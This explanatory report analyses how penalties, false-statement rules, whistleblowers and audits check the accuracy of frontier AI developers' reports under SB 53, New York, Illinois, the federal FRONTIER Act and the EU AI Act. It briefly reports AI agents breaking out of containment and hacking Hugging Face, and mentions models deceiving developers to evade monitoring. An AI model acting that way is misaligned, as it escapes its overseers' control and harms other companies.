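# Penalties, false-statement law and whistleblowers as checks on the accuracy of frontier AI reports

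## What do AI developers have to report, and how can a report be false?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of companies build nearly all of them, and the best known are Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require such companies to report on their models, the dangers they find in them and what goes wrong. Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves, whose staff run most of the tests, keep the logs and write the summaries. The authorities receive the finished text.

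California passed the first of the US state laws on frontier AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has been in force since January 1, 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) credits it with inspiring the later laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act). All three center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's AI Act covers similar ground, but California requires developers to publish much of the material on a public website, while the EU requires them to send it directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025).

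Who has to report depends largely on training compute and, in California, revenue. SB 53, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and the developer has to notify the European Commission.

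### Who receives what, and who could check it

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the only item on the list that SB 53 does not require developers to report. The developer calculates the total itself. If the total is below 10^26, it does not have to publish a transparency report for that model, and the state has no figure to examine. Outsiders can only estimate the total.

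Test results are the most public item. When a large frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. (Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident.) Anyone with access to the released model can rerun a public benchmark on it. The tests that matter most for safety are harder to repeat, since they often use private question sets or internal monitoring. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the Anthropic risk report it examines relies substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal evaluation suites. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received a draft of an internal review and answers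 to more than two dozen questions, neither of which an ordinary reader gets.

In its frontier AI framework, a large developer describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The company must publish the framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the full version for five years. An outsider can compare the framework with a transparency report and look for gaps, but only the company's own records would show whether anyone there reviewed the safeguards before staff began using a model heavily.

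Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public doesn't see them, but from January 2027 the office will produce a yearly summary without names. A theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Actual harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and so does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

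In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. So an AI system's break-in at another company can be missing from the official record even if everyone followed the reporting rule. The victim of a hack can still disclose it, but a problem that stays inside a laboratory may have no outside witness.

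Risks from internal use are the least visible. Companies use their newest models themselves, sometimes for months, before releasing them or instead of releasing them, and outsiders can't test a model that only employees can reach. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company picks, a large frontier developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Only officials with a specific need to know may read it. The models can be well ahead of anything on the market. The public has evidence of this because Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, chose to publish charts of the company's progress in December 2026 (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*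 (2026) describes the November model as a marked jump over Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

### Counting to 10^26

Compute looks like the easiest of these items to get right, since it is one number with a simple formula:

training compute = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. Chips wait for data and for each other, so it is always well below 1.

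A developer running 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips at a utilisation of 0.4 would take 117 days to reach 10^26 operations. The chip count and utilisation come from Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute of AI models from outside, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*. An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in the 16-bit number format BF16. At 0.4 utilisation, the 25,000 chips together perform about 9.9 × 10^18 useful operations per second, or 8.5 × 10^23 per day.

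Now suppose the company spends 90 days on pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. It spends another 20 days on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training rewards the good attempts. Before all this, an older model had spent 10 days on the same chips writing some of the training text. (The days are invented, and utilisation in reinforcement learning is usually lower, but the example keeps it constant.)

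| What the company counts | Chip days | Total operations | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 90 | 7.7 × 10^25 | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 110 | 9.4 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus writing the training text | 120 | 1.03 × 10^26 | Yes |

SB 53's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so the pretraining figure alone is not enough. The statute does not mention machine-written training text or distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the larger model's compute belongs in the smaller one's total. Including it could immediately put a distilled model over the compute threshold. Nesov guesses that Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, may partly be a product of distillation.

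It is harder for an outsider to tell whether a training run crossed the legal threshold, even if they know the exact number of chips and days. H100s run about twice as fast in the 8-bit format (FP8) as in BF16, and SB 53 counts operations the same way at any precision. Nesov's comment also considers utilisation values from 0.3 to 0.7. Depending on the format and utilisation, the same 25,000 chips running for the same 110 days could have performed anything from 7 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^26 operations. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 is near the bottom of that range.

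### Five ways to be wrong

The imaginary company can put out a wrong figure in several ways, and the law does not treat them alike.

A company can lie, for example by reporting 20 days of reinforcement learning when its logs show 30, enough to put the model over the threshold. It can also mislead by selection, publishing only the pretraining figure, correctly labeled, and letting readers take it for the total. Kaplan's data show how much selective reporting of test results could mislead. Three Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly identical pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text), but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan published both measures, but a company that published only the loss would have left readers believing that almost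 nothing had changed.

Omission is simpler and probably more tempting. The company publishes no transparency report, or files no incident report, and waits to see whether anyone notices. A report can also be false through honest error. If a faulty dashboard shows a utilisation of 0.40 when the true value is 0.43, a reported 9.4 × 10^25 should have been 1.01 × 10^26. Finally, the company can read an ambiguous definition in its own favour. It leaves out the 10 days of text-writing because the statute doesn't mention them, and keeps a memo from its lawyers saying so.

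SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management. For large frontier developers, it also forbids such statements about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The law therefore covers lies but not honest errors caused by, for example, a faulty dashboard, which seems right. Failing to publish a required document or report an incident is a separate violation, so a company can also be penalized for these omissions if someone discovers them. A company that adopts an interpretation favourable to itself is a harder case, because a careful memo justifying that interpretation gives it a decent claim to good faith. It is also unclear whether a compute figure on its own counts as a statement "about catastrophic risk".

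In the discussion under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the law, one participant guessed that bad faith would be pretty hard to prove in court. Another worried that if false statements about catastrophic risk are punishable, the safest course for companies is to say nothing about it in interviews and blog posts. Someone pointed out in reply that companies still have to publish their frameworks and risk assessments. That requirement doesn't cover voluntary remarks, though, which are the source of much of what the public knows about these companies.

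The liar, the company with the faulty dashboard and the company with the memo may all report the same number, 9.4 × 10^25, and look the same from outside. They differ in what their staff knew and when, and the evidence for that is in messages, logs and spreadsheets on company servers.

### What Anthropic's disclosure did to the outside estimates

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point on X that day and added, as 机器之心 reported, that many of the models were far below 10^26. According to backslashN, the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so it appears to follow SB 53's method of counting.

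Under the wording of SB 53, most of the year's Claude models would then not be frontier models. Anthropic would not have to publish transparency reports for them, and the statute only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations, and Nesov thinks its largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceed that.

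Nesov had estimated that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, three times the legal threshold. After the disclosure he lowered his estimate. He suggested that Anthropic might have trained in BF16 rather than FP8, at a utilisation of around 0.4, with less text relative to the model's size, and with the equivalent of 25,000 H100s rather than 50,000. The revision is reasonable, but other combinations would fit the new total equally well, and an estimate adjusted to match a company's statement can no longer test that statement.

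Nothing public suggests that Kaplan's statement is wrong, but it is hard to see how anyone outside Anthropic would find out if it were. Kaplan said "most" without listing the models, so an outsider has no specific model's total to try to refute. And if estimates can be off by a factor of three or more, a developer whose true total is 2 × 10^26 could report half of that without looking suspicious.

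In the thread, backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since strong models seem to need less hardware than the agreements' designers assumed. Nesov was less sure, because much depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. The problem is more immediate for reporting laws. Radar Digital reports Kaplan's view that compute is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do. If he is right, the legal compute threshold is in the wrong place as well as hard to check from outside.

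California's legislators anticipated some of this. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definition of a frontier model, and to consider whether parties other than the developer could verify that a model meets it. An earlier version of the bill would also have required independent audits from 2030, but its authors dropped them to meet opposition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

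### Three checks

Ziosi and colleagues describe the design of SB 53 as "trust but verify", meaning that companies disclose information and government bodies have the power to verify it. The statute's provisions for verification are weaker than those for disclosure, since it provides for no inspections. That leaves three ways a false report might be exposed or punished.

Sanctions are legal punishments for false statements, meant to make lying not worth the risk. Under SB 53, the sanction is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Whistleblowers are insiders who report wrongdoing to an authority, their employer or the public. SB 53 protects some of them, mainly employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. In an independent audit, an outside body with access to the developer's records, systems and staff reports whether the developer's statements are correct.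 Illinois was the first US state to require frontier developers to have one.

In the worked case, the company ran 30 days of reinforcement learning but reported 20. The attorney general could sue over the false figure, but would first have to find out about it. The engineers who ran the jobs know the real number and might disclose it. An auditor with access to the cluster's logs could add up the days without waiting for anyone to come forward.

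## What do US state laws charge for a false AI report?

A California lawsuit over the ten missing days of reinforcement learning would depend on two short passages of SB 53. Section 22757.12(e) bans certain false statements. Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation and allows only the state's attorney general to sue for it. A civil penalty is money that a court orders a company to pay to the state, without a criminal conviction. Both passages are in the signed version of the act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

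### What the ban covers

No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management. A further ban on such statements about compliance with a frontier AI framework applies only to large frontier developers.

The act doesn't define "materially". In other areas of law, a false statement is usually material if it could change the decision of someone relying on it, and a California court would probably start from that definition. Getting a release date wrong by a day would not be material, but it would certainly be material to write that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon when the company's own tests showed that it could.

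The ban applies to statements made anywhere, including in documents the act doesn't require. A company could break it in a chief executive's interview, a blog post or a confidential summary for the Office of Emergency Services.

The ban's subject matter is much narrower. A catastrophic risk has to come from one of three things a frontier model might do: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The risk must also be foreseeable and large enough to meet the act's threshold of deaths, injuries or property damage, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The ban therefore doesn't cover an inflated coding score or an invented privacy safeguard,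 though either might break another law, since the act leaves other laws in place.

The ban also covers only statements about risk from frontier models, and a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations does not count as one. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below that threshold, as Kaplan wrote, a false statement about the dangers of one of those models would not break this rule, however capable the model was. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has made such a statement. The same limit would apply to any company whose training became efficient enough, so the ban covers less of what companies tell the public as their methods improve.

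The prohibition on false statements about the framework has a different weakness, since the developer writes the framework. The act lists ten topics that the framework must address, from risk thresholds to the security of model weights, but sets no standard for any of them. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every model before release, while another promises to seek outside input where appropriate. If neither consults anyone, the attorney general can check the first company's promise against the record, but the second company can claim full compliance, which would be hard to disprove. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer the second wording.

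### Good faith is only half of the exception

The exception applies only if the company believed its statement and the statement was reasonable given what the company knew. An honest but careless statement isn't protected, so the attorney general can win without showing that anyone lied.

At the company with the faulty dashboard, the engineers' honest belief that utilisation was 0.40 shows good faith, but not that the belief was reasonable. Whether it was reasonable to trust the dashboard depends on what else they knew. The company is probably safe if nobody had reason to doubt the dashboard, but it may not be if two engineers had complained for weeks that the numbers looked wrong. For the company with the lawyers' memo, its reading of the statute may be reasonable, but emails showing that managers chose the number first and ordered the memo afterwards would undermine its claim to good faith.

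For false statements, the act leaves the courts to decide who has to prove any of this, although it does assign the burden of proof in lawsuits over retaliation against employees. The choice matters a great deal, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence about what it knew.

### A false compute figure

California's attorney general could argue that a false figure for training compute is a statement about catastrophic risk. The state's legislators used a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify models that might pose such a risk, so a company that reports 9.4 × 10^25 is telling the public that its model is not in that group.

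The defence would answer that compute describes how a company made a model, not what the model might do. The required contents of a transparency report give this argument some support, because they range from the release date and supported languages to summaries of risk assessments but do not include compute. Kaplan's view that compute is no longer a sufficient guide to capability would also help the defence, since the more loosely compute is connected to danger, the harder it is to treat a statement about compute as a statement about danger. The defence probably has the better argument when the company only states the figure, but not when it uses the figure to reassure people that the model is safe.

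The attorney general can avoid the question by seeking a penalty for a missing report instead. With 30 days of reinforcement learning, the hypothetical company's true total is 1.03 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model whatever the company reported. A large frontier developer that releases a frontier model without a transparency report has failed to publish a required document, and the maximum penalty for this is also $1 million. The good-faith exception applies only to the ban on false statements, so an honest mistake about the total is no defence to the missing report. The mistake should still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

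A company can't necessarily avoid the law by stopping a training run early. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model, and the definition counts the computing power the developer "intends to use" as well as what it has used. Planning documents could therefore show that a company was covered by the law before its chips had performed 10^26 operations.

This indirect route works only if the lie hides that the company crossed the threshold. A company might use 2 × 10^26 operations, report 1.2 × 10^26 and publish its transparency report on time. No document is missing, and the larger number triggers no further duty under SB 53. Unless a court accepts that the figure is about catastrophic risk, the company has understated its compute by 40% without breaking the act.

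### Who pays, and how often

SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty applies only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue last year would not count as large. If it knowingly published a false account of its model's dangers, it would break the law, but the attorney general could not seek a penalty under section 22757.15.

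A young company can spend investors' money on a training run of 10^26 operations long before it has large revenues, so exempting smaller companies from the penalty for lying could matter. While the bill was pending, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued in a joint letter that small companies can build risky models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They asked legislators to regulate by the model's risk and not the developer's size. Lawmakers had a reason to spare smaller companies the paperwork, but the exemption from the penalty is harder to justify because telling the truth adds little to the work of compliance.

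For the companies that can be penalised, the total depends on what counts as one violation, which the act doesn't define. Suppose a large developer falsely claims that its model can't evade human control. The claim appears in the transparency report, in a blog post on the same day and in the next four quarterly summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million if violations are counted by falsehood, or $6 million if they are counted by statement. The wording slightly favours the attorney general, because the penalty falls on a developer that "makes a statement" in violation of the ban, and this one made six. The company would reply that it repeated a single claim, which should count as one violation.

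A company that makes a false statement may also face a separate penalty for failing to comply with its own framework. For example, a framework might require a review of the safeguards before staff use a model extensively. If the company skips the review and then reports that it took place, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for skipping it and up to another $1 million for the false report.

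SB 53 has no daily penalty, so a company would probably pay no more for a false report that stays on its website for a year than for one it corrects in a week. The law also sets no minimum penalty and lists no factors for judging severity. Its penalty section doesn't mention court orders to correct a false report, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential filings, can't sue over them itself.

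### How $10 million became $1 million

California's SB 53 had a maximum penalty of $10 million, with several tiers that rose with the seriousness of the violation, until it was amended the week before a hearing on September 11, 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for that hearing, *SB 53* (2025), describes the amendments as a response to opponents' concerns. The amendments replaced the tiers with a single maximum of $1 million and added the good-faith exception. They also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, which exempted more companies from any penalty.

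State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed tougher penalties in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A developer whose model caused death, injury or certain other harms would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. Those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, the bill's lower limit, and $100 million and $300 million for one that cost $1 billion. These penalties were for harm, not false reports, so the comparison with SB 53 is loose. But they would have risen with the cost of training, while SB 53's maximum is the same for a company with $600 million in revenue as for one with $60 billion.

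The trade groups called even the lower figure of $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked unsuccessfully for at least 60 days in which a company could fix a violation before facing a penalty. They had a point about paperwork, since the good-faith exception doesn't cover missing documents or late incident reports. But $1 million is the maximum, and a court has to consider severity, so it can charge very little for a form that arrives a week late. Anthropic supported the bill, writing in its letter that it would, among other things, make companies publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks, backed by monetary penalties.

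### New York and Illinois charge more the second time

New York also reduced its penalties. When the RAISE Act passed both houses of the state legislature in 2025, it set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat violation. Amendments in March 2026 lowered these to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois also set its maximums at $1 million and $3 million.

| Law | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a repeat | Stage in December 2026 |
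|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million | $1 million | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million | $3 million | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois Act | $1 million | $3 million | Signed in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | $1 million, with each day a separate violation | The same | Bill in Congress |

The three state laws each set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation, so a company could owe up to $3 million if one false report broke all three. The higher maximum for repeat violations suits failures the state can see as they happen, such as missing a deadline every year, but it is less effective against a false report that goes undetected. A developer could publish false reports for five models before anyone discovered the first, and if only a violation after an earlier finding counts as a repeat, the lower maximum would apply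 to all five.

### The federal bill

On July 23, 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its penalties look far heavier than the states', since each day a violation continues would count as a separate violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. A developer that failed to publish a required report for a year could owe up to $365 million. The penalties would also apply to every frontier developer, which would close California's gap for smaller companies.

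The ban on false statements in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is weaker than the one in California's SB 53 in two ways. First, it applies only to transparency reports, so it wouldn't cover a lie in an interview, a blog post, an incident report or a confidential summary of internal risks. The last two would be left to the general federal law on false statements to the government. Second, the developer must "knowingly" make the inaccurate statement or convey the false impression, while under SB 53 an unreasonable mistake is enough. The bill also keeps an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but it isn't obvious what that adds, since few people knowingly write something inaccurate in good faith.

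The federal ban is broader in one respect, because it covers any subject that a transparency report must address, including a model's intended uses and the restrictions on it, whether or not the falsehood is material. Training compute is not one of those subjects either, so a false compute figure would probably escape the federal ban more easily than the Californian one.

The daily penalty also may not apply to a knowingly false report, though the sponsors could settle this by adding a sentence. Failing to publish a report is plainly a violation that continues each day. But a developer's lawyers would argue that a false statement is a violation only on the day the report is published, even if the report stays online for a year. The maximum penalty would then be $1 million, compared with $365 million for publishing nothing over the same year. A prosecutor would answer that a report with knowingly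 false results doesn't contain the required information, so the company has failed to publish a proper report on every one of those days.

The bill treats some other falsehoods separately:

- Large frontier developers would have to register with the Department of Commerce, and false information in the registration would cost $10,000 for each day of noncompliance. Registration covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. There is no requirement that the developer knew the information was false.
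- Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need regular assessments by an independent verification organization (IVO), an auditor with a government licence. After each one, the developer would report to the department on the findings. A material misrepresentation or omission in that report would cost up to $1 million per violation, again counted by the day and with no need to prove knowledge.

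The definition of "large" also differs from the states'. It requires only $50 million in revenue over three years but at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, so it would cover a young company that trains expensive models but sells little.

The US attorney general and the attorney general of any state that had opted in to receive the developers' reports could sue for these penalties and ask a court to order compliance. That would give the law many more potential enforcers than SB 53 has, but federal suits would take priority. A state would normally have to give notice before suing. If the US attorney general had already sued a company over a violation, no state could sue over it while the federal case was pending. A federal suit filed after a state's would put the state's case on hold, and the state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

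In return for these powers, the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democratic cosponsor, lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of this ban. A state might argue that duties already in force are not "new", but the summary and the ban on enforcing such laws make that argument difficult. California would also have little room to resist, since SB 53 by its own terms does not apply wherever federal law preempts (overrides) it. States could still act against false advertising and fraud under general laws that don't single out AI developers.

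An earlier draft, which Obernolte and Trahan proposed in June 2026, would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill has no end date and lacks the whistleblower protections that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists among the draft's contents.

Replacing state laws with the proposed federal law would increase the penalties for publishing nothing and expose smaller companies to a penalty for the first time. But California's ban on careless or dishonest statements about catastrophic risk, which applies wherever a company makes them, would probably end, and nothing equally broad would replace it. The preemption clause also has no delayed start date, while developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish a federal framework. During that year,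 a state might be unable to penalise a developer for falsely claiming to comply with a framework that federal law did not yet require.

The bill would also make the compute threshold harder to lower. A new official in the Department of Commerce could raise the figure of 10^26 operations but not reduce it, and states could no longer set lower thresholds. If capable models continue to need less compute, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

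None of this is close to certain. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that in late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was still pressing for a September markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. After the attack on Hugging Face, he wanted to add rules on containing AI models. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Bills that haven't passed lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, two days after New York's penalties take effect.

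## How does the European Union punish incorrect information?

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model for giving a false answer. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the current wording. A developer with €20 billion in revenue could owe up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The €15 million maximum applies only to developers with less than €500 million in revenue, roughly the companies that California exempts from penalties.

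The article covers information that is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the Commission asks for a model's total training compute and the developer sends only the pretraining figure, the answer is incomplete even if the developer labels that figure accurately. The error doesn't have to be material or concern catastrophic risk. A company that used 2 × 10^26 operations and reported 1.2 × 10^26 might well avoid a penalty under SB 53, but the same answer could lead to a fine in Europe.

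The Commission has to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. EU law has no separate exception for good faith, but an honest mistake by a careful company isn't negligent. The company with the faulty dashboard is therefore in much the same position as in California.

The European rule is narrower than SB 53 in one way. It covers information that a developer supplies to the authorities, so it probably does not cover a lie in an interview or a blog post.

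### The lower fine in Article 99(5)

A second rule on false information, Article 99(5), sets a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. The rule, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 99.5*, covers answers that companies give to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that certify products. It would typically apply to a firm that sells software for screening job applicants and misleads a national regulator about it. Such a firm makes an AI system, meaning a finished product, and may never have trained a general-purpose model.

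Until the summer of 2026, Article 101 applied roughly to model developers and Article 99(5) to everyone else. Then the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The amendments made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, solely responsible for most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on its own models, fits that description. A new provision, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c* page, applies the lower fine to false answers about these systems.

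The developer with €20 billion in turnover therefore risks a fine of up to €600 million for a false answer about its model, but only up to €200 million for a false answer about the chatbot it built on that model. Some questions will be hard to assign to one or the other. For example, a safeguard against helping with weapons may depend partly on the model's training and partly on a separate filter, and the developer's lawyers would have a strong incentive to call it a feature of the chatbot.

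The AI Office's powers to investigate are stronger where the fine is lower. For AI systems, the Omnibus lets the office's inspectors enter business premises, copy records and question staff. The office can also charge a company for each day it withholds correct answers during an inspection, up to 5% of average daily turnover on the most likely reading of the text, or about €2.7 million a day for the same developer. But the inspection power covers only premises in the EU, so inspectors could not use it to enter a data center in Texas.

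The Omnibus did not amend Articles 52, 91, 92 or 101, which govern notifications, requests for information, evaluations and fines for model developers. It also did not change the wording or amounts in Article 99(5), although artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* page shows other changes to Article 99. One new paragraph caps fines for small mid-cap companies (those just above the EU's limits for small and medium-sized businesses) at the lower of the two maximums instead of the higher. Article 101 has no equivalent provision.

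### The notification and the compute figure

Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must first notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes the compute threshold of 10^25 operations, or after it becomes known that the model will pass it. The company in the worked example, with its 25,000 H100 chips, would reach the threshold on the twelfth day of pretraining. Since the company planned to train for 90 days, it knew this in advance, and its two weeks could have run out before pretraining began.

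The company has to show in its notification that the model passed the threshold, but not by how much. Reporting a false total of 9.4 × 10^25 instead of 1.03 × 10^26 therefore gains it nothing at this stage, since both are about ten times the threshold. The EU's lower threshold also matters for Anthropic, because it would cover any Claude model that took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which California's would not.

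A developer can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject that argument. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model once it learns that the model exists. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, so a rival or a customer might notice that a model is missing. Failing to notify is itself an infringement, with the same maximum fine of 3% or €15 million.

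European law is also clearer than SB 53 about what to count. Recital 111, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the AI Act, says that training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, as well as pretraining and fine-tuning. Recitals guide courts but don't bind them. Still, the lawyers' memo would help the company that left out ten days of generating training text much less under EU law than under California law.

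Annex XI of the act requires the developer's technical documentation to cover the training time and the computing resources used in training, such as the number of operations. SB 53 has no such requirement. The developer keeps the documentation until the Commission asks for it.

### Requests, evaluations and fines

The Commission can send a developer a request for information, which may cover the technical documentation and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for a false answer. A developer may let its lawyers reply, but remains fully responsible for what they write.

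Suppose the company sends documentation that records 20 days of reinforcement learning, when the logs show 30. The Commission could fine the company under Article 101, but it has no obvious reason to doubt the document, because 20 days is plausible.

The Commission can also test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for doing so: the answers to a request were insufficient for judging compliance, or the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. The AI Office therefore can't spot-check a developer whose paperwork looks complete unless it is investigating systemic risks. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before any test.

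The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows for access during an evaluation to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The regulation took effect on August 10, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may require the developer to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. It may also appoint outside experts, and in judging their independence it must look at any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

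For test results, this access comes close to what an auditor would want. If a developer reports that its model failed a set of dangerous biology tasks, the evaluators can give the model those tasks again. They can do much less to check a compute figure, because training compute depends on both the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model and the amount of data it processed, and the weights reveal only the first. The regulation mentions the infrastructure for hosting a model but not the cluster that trained it. The Commission might argue that employee-level access extends to training logs, but Article 92 is about access to the model. More likely it would request the logs under Article 91, and the company that made the false statement would supply them.

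The Commission can open formal proceedings if it suspects an infringement, and it may use its other powers before then. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the EU market. Losing that market could easily cost a large developer more than the fine. However, the Commission can order interim measures only when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and an understated compute total would rarely meet that condition.

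Before fining a developer, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes, and must be correct and complete. The developer can see redacted versions of the documents cited in the findings, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file. The implementing regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing. The developer can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

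When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the amount proportionate. It must also consider any commitments the developer made, including those in codes of practice. There is no formula, so two developers that told the same lie could pay very different sums. SB 53, by contrast, probably doesn't take duration into account.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. Each investigative step, such as a new request, restarts the five-year period, normally up to a total of ten years. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed because of misleading information. These periods are long for an industry that replaces its models every few months. An engineer who leaves an AI company in 2029 would still have time to report a false figure from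 2026.

### What has happened since August 2026

The duties for model developers began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The AI Office then gained the powers to request information, demand access to models, require measures against risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an official Commission question-and-answer page. The page also describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the office's first tool of choice, both before and after that date.

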